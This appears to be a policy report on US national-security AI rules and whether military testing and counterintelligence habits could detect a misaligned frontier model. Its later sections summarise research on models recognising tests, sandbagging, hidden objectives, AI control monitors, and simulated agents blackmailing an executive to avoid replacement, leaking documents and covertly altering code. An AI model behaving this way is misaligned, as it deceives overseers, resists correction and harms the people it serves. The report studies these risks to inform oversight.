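President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. The accompanying framework banned some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to test high-impact uses under realistic conditions and obtain an independent evaluation. The memorandum also called for the government's AI Safety Institute to test new frontier models from willing companies, including for the ability to carry out malicious behavior autonomously. This testing came closer to addressing misalignment than anything in the current rules, though it measured what a model could do more than what it was inclined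 to do.

On June 5, 2026, the White House's NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance," which must include the framework even though the text does not name it. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the old memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left forces dependent on single vendors. NSPM-11 gave officials until September 3 to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. The policy had to be consistent with M-25-21 only to the extent the officials considered appropriate. NSPM-11 did not require them to publish the policy or the annex.

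NSPM-11 requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct the system. An agency could reject a model for lacking either, but the memorandum sets no threshold for them and gives no instructions for when a model already in use falls short. It defines "AI incident response," which covers malfunctions and unintentional failures, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text.

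Observers disagree about whether these changes loosen or tighten oversight. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses NSPM-11 of paying lip service to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the June directives as a shift toward a more cautious, "custodial" stance. Klare has a point about the companies, because the government now watches their most capable models more closely. EPIC's description better fits the government's own use of AI, since agencies no longer have a published list of prohibited uses.

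The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) is the clearest example of this closer monitoring. It set up the voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities, so a model that deceives its users would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it does not govern how agencies use a model afterwards.

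Norris reports in *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* that another June memorandum gave the NSA emergency directive authority over national security systems. This authority may be the best existing basis for a warning that binds several agencies at once. It would suit a model caught planting flaws in software, but a model that slanted its intelligence summaries would be hard to describe as a cybersecurity threat.

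### The rules for weapons and the push for speed

The most detailed testing rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before forces use them. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. The reprogramming requirement would be hard for a frontier model to meet, because correcting its behavior means training a new version. If the algorithms change substantially, the reviews start again.

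The directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks notes. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it doesn't explain what level is appropriate or who decides. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews but not the testing requirements.

These rules do not cover most frontier models. The directive excludes cyber tools and any system that is not a weapon, so a model that breaks into an enemy's network or summarizes intelligence does not need this review. The directive does cover software that ranks targets inside a weapon system. It is less clear whether it covers a targeting platform that sends targets to many weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon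 system.

NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by September 3 and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to study the risks, including friendly fire and the possibility that an adversary would deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on June 10 would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. Liang's (2026) *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

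The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, by contrast, puts speed first. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers the department now treats as "operational risks." GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that a Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless a statute imposes it. Read literally, that power covers the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which is only department policy. The strategy is the only document discussed here that uses the word "alignment" about the military's own models, and it does so to argue that delay is the greater danger.

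### Why exempt national security at all?

Governments defend separate rules on grounds of secrecy, speed and command. A public assessment of a targeting tool could show an enemy what the tool looks for and how to fool it. A rival may also field a comparable model while an agency is still completing the required paperwork, and NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy." Governments also argue that soldiers answer to commanders, who answer to elected leaders, and that an outside regulator able to switch off a system in wartime would break the chain of command.

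Critics object that exempting national-security uses leaves the riskiest ones with the least outside review. M-25-21 requires civilian agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but it does not require this of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. After Directive 3000.09 was updated in 2023, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review it requires, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

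Secrecy justifies keeping a review closed but not leaving it to the people who want the tool, since inspectors general and congressional committees already examine classified programs. The objection that rules interfere with the chain of command is weaker still when the military imposes the rules on itself, because a defense secretary who orders a shutdown is using that chain. The need for speed is the hardest objection to answer. An official cannot know in advance which delayed review would have caught a serious fault, and in wartime the harm from waiting is usually easier to see. Even so, the need for speed is a better argument for an emergency waiver with an expiry date than for a standing board whose job is to remove obstacles.

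### Contracts as regulation

Where published rules are limited, contracts set many of the terms. George Washington University's *The NSA's Continued Use of Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the view of Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law there, that Pentagon contracts with technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations. NSPM-11 encourages this by directing agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to stop suppliers from disabling a model. A legal analysis on Mondaq predicts that the rest of the memorandum's policy will become contract requirements too.

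A contract can be a good safety tool. The parties can write one for a particular model in weeks, and it could require the supplier to report signs of misalignment or share its test results. But only the parties can enforce it, and on a classified network the supplier cannot see whether its customer has broken the terms.

Contracts also leave it unclear who must look for a fault. A legal commentary, *Governance as a "Blocker"*, argues that the "any lawful use" clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. According to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, Emil Michael put the duty on the companies when speaking about hacking models such as Mythos. The two positions are compatible because Michael was talking about what companies release to the public. When a model runs on a classified network, though, the company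 knows how it trained the model but not how the model behaves in use, while the agency knows how it behaves but not how it was trained.

### One model on both sides of the line

Both sets of rules applied to uses of Claude in 2025. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, M-25-21 covered any use that seriously affected people's safety. For any such use, the agency would have had to test Claude for that purpose, monitor the results and stop if it could not control the risk.

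The Pentagon's security checks on Claude Gov covered the data and the company, not the model's behavior. The civilian testing duty did not apply. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic's safeguards could not intervene as they could on the commercial version. Any duty to report serious incidents would have had little practical effect, since Anthropic could not see them.

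For about the first fifteen months that the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the October 2024 framework partly substituted for civilian AI safety rules. Officers who made the model's output the main basis for a dangerous decision would have needed realistic tests and an independent evaluation, or a waiver. If they used it only to summarize reports that a person then weighed, they could have argued that the framework's strictest rules did not apply. The framework's rules lapsed in June 2026, while Claude was still running on classified networks. The models that replaced Claude arrived under NSPM-11, whose public text requires agencies to test them but does not require anyone to switch off a model that tests badly.

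## Can military testing detect a misaligned model?

Military testing can catch a model that misbehaves often, or in a situation the testers thought to try. It is much less likely to catch one that misbehaves rarely, or that behaves well because it has recognized a test. Developers and outside researchers have the same difficulty, but an agency deciding whether to trust a frontier model often has little evidence besides testing.

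### From cloud review to approval

The record in Anthropic's lawsuit describes in unusual detail how a model reaches military users. Claude first had to pass a security review of the cloud service it would run on. FedRAMP, a federal program, does these reviews for all agencies, and in June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration cleared Claude at FedRAMP's strictest level. That level covers about 400 security measures, including encryption, access logs and plans for restoring service after a failure, but a model could meet all of them and still give its users bad advice.

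Before each new Claude model goes onto a military system, the cloud provider and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The evaluators write prompts that imitate real work and compare the model's answers with baselines and with human answers. To test a tool that summarizes intelligence, they might give the model reports that analysts have already summarized and count the facts it leaves out or invents. Anthropic does not run or supervise this work and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

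An official then approves the model for operational use and accepts the remaining risk. Two careful officials could disagree about whether that risk is tolerable.

Judge Rita Lin thought the existence of these tests counted against the government. Emil Michael had warned of hidden biases in Claude, and she noted that nothing in the record explained why the Pentagon's own tests would miss them. Her criticism of the evidence was fair, but she had no reason to examine how well the tests work, and they could easily miss a hidden bias.

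Test and evaluation developed around equipment that breaks, performs poorly or lets an intruder in. A radio with a bad solder joint fails on a realistic test range about as often as in the field, and a gap in a network's defenses stays open while testers look for it. But a misaligned model's bad behavior may be too rare to turn up in a few thousand trials, or may depend on circumstances the trials leave out. The model may also behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test.

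### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, now the Super Intelligence Office, has run red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. In one, more than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts used three language models for military medical tasks, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions. In January 2025 the office reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Clinicians are good at finding such flaws because they know what a right answer looks like, but they were not looking for a model that answers correctly until some condition changes.

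The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, gives the Pentagon an independent opinion on whether its weapons work. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. A frontier model needs the same kind of test, because it can do well on a benchmark and still fail when an officer relies on it during an operation.

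In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing-oversight office from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he said the office did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cut would save $300 million a year. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded think tank that supported the office, received notice ending all its tasks there, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

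Several former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought the cut could speed up fielding at the risk of losing independent oversight. Others told Defense One that the test office's second opinions might get worse without weapons becoming less safe. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, some in fields they did not know. The office had 173 programs on its oversight list in 2025, or nearly four for each of the 45 people left. Staff also worried that the military services could avoid some tests by buying through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition.

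Even at full strength, the office would probably not have tested most frontier models. It oversees major weapons programs and any others that its director or the defense secretary adds, and they are unlikely to add a chatbot on a workplace portal. Maven is a better candidate because it is a program of record, but the office would have to oversee it with less than half its former staff.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, knows more about frontier models but has no authority over which ones the military chooses. It tests companies' models with their cooperation, as well as models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped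 into their work. Most of the center's published results concern what a model can do, or what an attacker can make it do, and reveal less about what it would do on its own initiative.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times on realistic tasks and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 0.1 percent, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit.

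At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a model that agencies use a million times a month could fail about 1,000 times a month. GenAI.mil handled roughly 11 million prompts a month in its first five months, so the same rate could produce about 11,000 failures a month.

| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
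| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three million test runs are practical if a computer can mark the answers, but much less so if an intelligence analyst has to read each one.

The number of runs can also mislead. If testers run 30 tasks 100 times each and see no misbehavior, they learn a lot about those 30 situations but much less about others. They can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 10 percent of situations like these.

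If a model strangely refused 1,000 requests, staff would notice within days, and the agency could then fix or drop the model. A flaw that the model deliberately wrote into working software would be much worse, because a single one could let an intruder in, and a reviewer who found it might take it for an honest mistake.

The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's users are about to replace it in the middle of an operation once in every 100,000 uses, and that it misbehaves in one in ten of those cases. It would then misbehave about once in a million uses, and a random sample of 3,000 runs would miss the problem 99.7 percent of the time. A tester who thought of the situation and staged it 50 times would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching the misbehavior. Knowing which situations to stage helps far more than running extra tests,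 provided the model takes the staged situation for a real one.

### When the model recognizes the test

If the same model recognizes nine out of ten staged situations as tests and behaves well in those, the chance of catching it in 50 attempts drops from 99.5 percent to 39 percent. If it recognizes all of them, the chance is zero no matter how many the testers stage.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one test transcript and one real one, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Both the model and people did better with transcripts of agents at work than with ordinary chats. This is a concern because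 an agent that goes wrong can do more damage than a chatbot. The models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones are probably better at telling the two apart.

Models can behave better when they recognize a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports evidence of this. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to follow written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, covert actions by the o3 model fell from 13 percent of runs to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and when the researchers edited the reasoning to remove that idea, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement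 was therefore a response to the test itself. Anthropic saw the same pattern when it suppressed test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement, described in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was that the model recognizing that it was being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment.

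Tests do sometimes catch misconduct. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, working partly with Anthropic, tested frontier models as agents in simulated high-stakes jobs. Some agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. An agency could stage similar scenarios with its own tools and data. But a model may take an artificial scenario for fiction and play the villain, so a simulation can make a model look worse than it is as well as better. An official who wants to keep the model could use that doubt to dismiss a bad result.

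### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers can test their detection methods by planting a flaw in a model and asking colleagues to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in training, even by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and to conceal that goal. Four teams then tried to find the goal without being told what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed.

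Pentagon testers have more access than the unsuccessful team had but less than the successful teams. They can get the weights on a classified network, but suppliers don't normally hand over their training data. The weights are also of little use without specialists who can study them. The main method in the Anthropic record, comparing answers to mission-like prompts, is closest to what the unsuccessful team could do.

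The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) led a harder exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones did. Giving a sandbagging model a little extra training on a correct answer brought out its hidden ability. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

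These experiments are an imperfect guide to how well testing would find a flaw that training produced by accident. A planted flaw may be easier to find, because the teams know that something may be there, or harder, because the people who planted it tried to hide it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's own case

Suppliers can study a model for months with the training data at hand, so their evidence should be better than an agency's. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The report considers eight ways this could happen, including a model undermining decisions inside a major government. The argument depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models probably cannot work against oversight without leaving traces. If that is right, finding no sign of serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none.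 Anthropic concedes that its models might hide misconduct better or recognize tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain situations might be harder to find.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

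The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. An agency could still learn a good deal from the reasons METR gave. A model that cannot do much harm is fairly safe whatever its goals, but agencies want frontier models for their capabilities. The National Security Agency, for example, wanted Mythos for its hacking skill.

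Part of Anthropic's argument also does not carry over to a classified network. The company reasons that a misaligned model would probably attempt harm more than once, that company monitors could see some of the attempts, and that the company would catch at least one in time to respond. Anthropic cannot see the risk scores in Claude Gov or intervene, so the agency would have to do the monitoring. Anthropic considers harm from customers' use of its models less likely than harm from its own use, partly because customers use the models less and for more conservative work. This reasoning is reasonable for most customers but weaker for an agency that carries out cyberattacks.

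Monitoring is difficult even for the supplier. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic clarified that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by Britain's AISI on December 2, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitors often read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes out while planning them, so they depend on that reasoning being a fair record of what the agent is doing.

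None of this shows that Claude is less trustworthy than the models that replaced it at the Pentagon. METR could criticize Anthropic's evidence because Anthropic had shown it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents running out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot that depended on the four companies agreeing to take part. The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone is ready to certify any of them. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

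### What military testers can do better

Military testers have some advantages over AI companies, including real missions to work from. A model receives only text, files and tool responses, so a past intelligence task replayed on the same network should be almost indistinguishable to it from a new one. This solves much of the problem of a model recognizing a test if the model reads and summarizes. It works less well for an agent, because a recording cannot respond when the agent does something the original staff did not do, and testers would have to simulate the rest.

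The armed forces also rehearse operations in large command exercises, where hundreds of people behave as though the operation were real. A model working among them would receive many of the same messages it would receive in a war. To test the staff as well, an organizer can have the model give a plausible wrong answer and see whether any officer notices, which would directly measure the automation bias that Lauren Kahn worries about. Red teams bring experience of enemies who look for whatever a system's designers forgot.

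The Pentagon has spent decades deciding how much testing is enough for weapons that rarely fail but kill people when they do. Part of that experience won't transfer to AI models. Engineers can trust a missile after a few test flights because they understand the physics well enough to predict how it will behave in conditions between the ones they tested. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how a model will respond to untested prompts from how it responded to tested ones, so each test supports a narrower conclusion.

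A better reason for confidence is that the copy on a classified network does not change, so every month of use adds to its record if somebody checks the work. Suppose reviewers pick 100,000 of the past month's uses at random and find no misconduct. They can then be 95 percent confident that the rate of misconduct is below about 0.003 percent. The sample comes from real work, and the model cannot tell in advance which uses people will review. Reviewers could still mistake sabotage for an ordinary error, and the sample will not include situations that have never come up, but this is much better evidence than 3,000 trials before approval.

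An agency loses most of that record whenever it changes models, because the replacement has different weights. The Pentagon wants to change models quickly as different suppliers take the lead, but an agency that always takes the newest model relies on the one it has observed for the least time.

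## Would counterintelligence habits make agencies distrust AI models?

While military testers check whether a system works, counterintelligence officers, who protect an agency from hostile spies, consider whether it might serve someone else. Intelligence agencies have always employed people whose loyalty they could not prove, and they have developed routines for managing that doubt. If they treated frontier models the same way, they might limit or drop a model they doubted sooner than a bank or a hospital would.

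### Treating a model like an employee

The basic counterintelligence habit is to assume that any trusted insider may be working for someone else. Agencies still employ insiders, but they arrange the work so that one traitor can do only limited damage. AI researchers have a similar approach called AI control. In a 2023 paper, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research assumed that a strong model was trying to slip hidden flaws into code. A weaker model, which they thought too limited to scheme, read the code and passed the most suspicious pieces to people. This method doesn't require anyone to decide whether the stronger model is aligned, which suits an agency that has no way of finding out.

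Agencies also limit each person's access to what the job requires. In one respect this is easier with a model, because a copy retains nothing from a finished task unless somebody stores it, while an analyst who changes jobs still remembers the old work. But models are often useful because they can process a lot of information at once. Maven's users, for example, value it for combining data from separate systems.

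Agencies require two people to approve some dangerous actions, because two colleagues are unlikely to both be traitors. Two copies of one model don't offer this protection because they have the same weights, so if one has a misplaced goal, the other has it too. The second approval has to come from a person, or at least from another company's model.

Vetting is the hardest counterintelligence habit to apply to AI models. Applicants for a Top Secret clearance list their past homes, jobs, debts and foreign contacts, and investigators interview people who know them. Officials look for a motive or weakness that a foreign service could exploit, such as a gambling debt or a relative abroad. A model has no debts or relatives, and the closest thing it has to a biography is the training record its supplier keeps. That record may not reveal a wrong goal, as with the agent that ignored its coin.

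The government keeps checking people after it grants them security clearances, increasingly through automatic searches of financial and criminal records. A person's past remains relevant at each check. A new version of a model has different weights, so checking it is more like vetting a new employee who has a reference from their predecessor.

Agencies also watch for odd behavior, such as an employee downloading files unrelated to the job. A model is easier to watch than a person because the agency can record every word it produces and replay a request to see whether the answer changes. Since the installed copy stays the same, a sudden change in its behavior must come from its instructions, data or tools. Claude Gov's monitor, which scores the risk of each prompt, could have been a start, but only if someone reviewed the scores.

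### AI agents as insiders

Some researchers already describe AI models as potential insider threats. In a June 2025 study subtitled *How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats*, Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. In another scenario, models passed confidential documents to a competitor.

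The researchers wrote the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. The models are also old by now. Still, the study describes a threat that ordinary counterintelligence is poorly suited to finding. Some of the models acted against their employer because of a goal in their instructions or the prospect of replacement, and nobody had recruited them, so an investigator looking for a foreign paymaster would not have found one.

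### The memo of March 2

The clearest official expression of distrust in a frontier model so far is the four-page memo in which Emil Michael justified designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He also warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" and that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party," which might contain "hidden biases or backdoors."

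Another of Michael's reasons was Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights," according to the appeals court's opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

One of the memo's two accusations is that Anthropic could interfere with a copy of its model that it had already delivered. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that the company has no such access, and the government's lawyers stopped relying on the accusation.

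The other accusation is that the model might already contain something harmful. This is harder to dismiss, because a fault from training would be in the installed copy even if Anthropic never touched it again. Bloomberg Government reported that at the appeals court hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of "red line" restrictions embedded in the software "that the government isn't aware of." That fear is reasonable and comes close to describing unverified alignment. But it applies to every frontier model, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) also observed, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than the others.

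The D.C. Circuit, which upheld one designation after Lin had struck down another, was more receptive to the government's doubts. The judges pressed both sides on whether the technology's "black box" nature justified the designation, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. In his majority opinion, Katsas traced the Pentagon's uncertainty about Claude to more specific evidence, namely the model's past refusals and the dispute over an overseas operation.

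The majority did not think the lack of a remote "kill switch" settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Bot Mutiny quotes the court as writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Katsas had said at the hearing that AI would be "totally different" three months later. The argument is sound, since a security officer who trusts today's employee still has to vet the next one, but it is a weaker reason for excluding Anthropic alone. Every supplier trains its next version where the Pentagon can't observe it, and the Pentagon can test each one before installing it.

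### A suspicion about the maker

Lin wrote that the only factor unique to Anthropic was "trust." The government argued that the company's hostility in the press meant nobody could rely on it to protect the integrity of its models. Michael had put it more bluntly on a podcast a few days after writing the memo, saying he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with Claude if it had a policy bias from Anthropic's "constitution, their culture, their people." Semafor reported that he said Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets.

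Michael would hardly have recommended Claude for airliners if he feared it was hiding dangerous flaws. His position makes sense if he thought the model had absorbed the company's opposition to some military uses. He was in effect judging Claude by its training, as a background check might judge a person by their upbringing. The constitution he mentioned is Claude's written set of principles. The appeals court's majority quoted Amodei's statement that training on it gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality."

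There is a good counterintelligence argument for judging an AI model by its maker. If every model is equally opaque, the maker's conduct is one of the few things that can distinguish one model from another. The maker also knows what went into the training and had the best opportunity to tamper with it. But judging the maker is a way to catch deliberate tampering. A loyal company can unknowingly give a model the wrong goal, so its loyalty is little evidence of whether the model is aligned.

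The Pentagon also did not publicly raise the same doubt about Anthropic's rivals. Two months after the memo, it announced agreements with eight other companies for work on classified networks. One of them, OpenAI, has also trained models to follow written rules. Hegseth seemed to think better of the other vendors because they had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but a counterintelligence officer would not normally take silence as proof of reliability. Lin pointed out that many defense technology vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update without detection.

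The Pentagon's counterintelligence staff played almost no part in the case against Anthropic. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had vetted and cleared the company, and the risk assessment came from Michael rather than the undersecretary for intelligence. Apart from documents that the Pentagon prepared after Hegseth's order, the file supporting the designation contained only one report by an outside vendor, dated February 26, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the Pentagon alleged. The case is therefore little evidence of how counterintelligence officers would judge a model.

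### How well the habits work on people

Agencies have often failed to apply these habits to their own staff. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. The CIA soon noticed that it was losing its Soviet sources, and the Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. Officials considered other explanations, including a breach in the agency's communications and betrayal by Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer. Meanwhile, Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a government salary and passed two polygraph tests. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

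Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, and the bureau never gave him a polygraph. At one point it assigned him to study possible Soviet penetrations of the FBI, which meant looking for himself. Investigators later spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, for Hanssen's crimes. An agency that uses one copy of a model to check another's work could repeat the FBI's mistake of assigning Hanssen that study, because both copies could be compromised in the same way.

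The evidence that exposed Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen came largely from their dealings with Moscow. Investigators matched Ames's bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI identified Hanssen after paying a Russian source for a file from Moscow that contained a recording of his voice. Tampering with a model by a foreign service might leave a similar trail. But a model that went wrong by accident would have no handler, so there would be no payments to trace and no defector to name it. Investigators would have only its behavior and its weights, which specialists are still learning to interpret.

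James Angleton's career shows the opposite failure. He ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974 and became convinced, partly by the Soviet defector Anatoliy Golitsyn, that Moscow had a mole inside the agency. His hunt found no mole, but it damaged the careers of loyal officers and made colleagues reluctant to recruit Soviet sources. When another defector, Yuri Nosenko, contradicted Golitsyn, Angleton and others believed he was a plant, and the CIA confined him for more than three years before accepting that he was genuine. In 1980 Congress authorized compensation for officers whom the hunt had harmed. The backlash against Angleton is often given as one reason the CIA was slow to look for Ames.

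Part of Angleton's trouble was that spies are rare, so screening for them flags mostly innocent people. If an agency of 10,000 people contains one spy, a method that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent people will flag about 500 innocent employees. The chance that any one flagged employee is the spy is roughly 1 in 600.

Models start from different odds than people do, but nobody agrees on what those odds are. In a hypothetical case, the same screening method flags a model, and two advisers who both reason correctly reach very different conclusions. One who had put the chance of serious misalignment at 1 in 20 should now put it at about 46 percent, while one who had started at 1 in 1,000 should put it at less than 2 percent.

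Angleton's other error was to treat reassuring evidence as part of the deception. This suspicion is partly justified for AI models, because a deceptive model may pass the same tests as a sound one. Taken to an extreme, though, it would apply equally to every frontier model and give an official no reason to drop one rather than another. General distrust would therefore be more likely to make agencies restrict each model's access than remove any model. Agencies already restrict their own employees in much the same way, and doing so with models can greatly reduce the harm a bad one does. But agencies would have to keep the restrictions in place despite pressure to make the model more useful, and they would still be relying on a model they could not verify.

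## What have agencies done when models misbehaved?

Since July 2025, models from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all misbehaved badly enough to make the news, and US defense or intelligence agencies were using or buying models from all three. No such agency has publicly said that it paused, restricted or reviewed a model because of these incidents, though some may have done so in secret. The National Security Agency carried out a classified review of several language models in November 2024, and the press didn't report it until February 2026. If the NSA had begun a similar review in August 2026, outsiders might not hear of it until late 2027.

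### Grok's public failures and xAI's contracts

The NSA's review found that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had security problems that other models, including Claude, did not have, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). The findings discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using it. The Pentagon's AI office also turned Grok down during the Biden administration, partly because its safeguards were weak and partly because xAI had not tried hard enough to break its own model. Agencies can therefore reject a model they judge harshly, though they lost little by doing so here because nobody in the department relied on Grok.

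In early July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called for a second Holocaust. xAI deleted some of the posts. Days later, on July 14, the company announced its Pentagon agreement, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025). The Pentagon did not publicly explain whether or how it had considered the posts.

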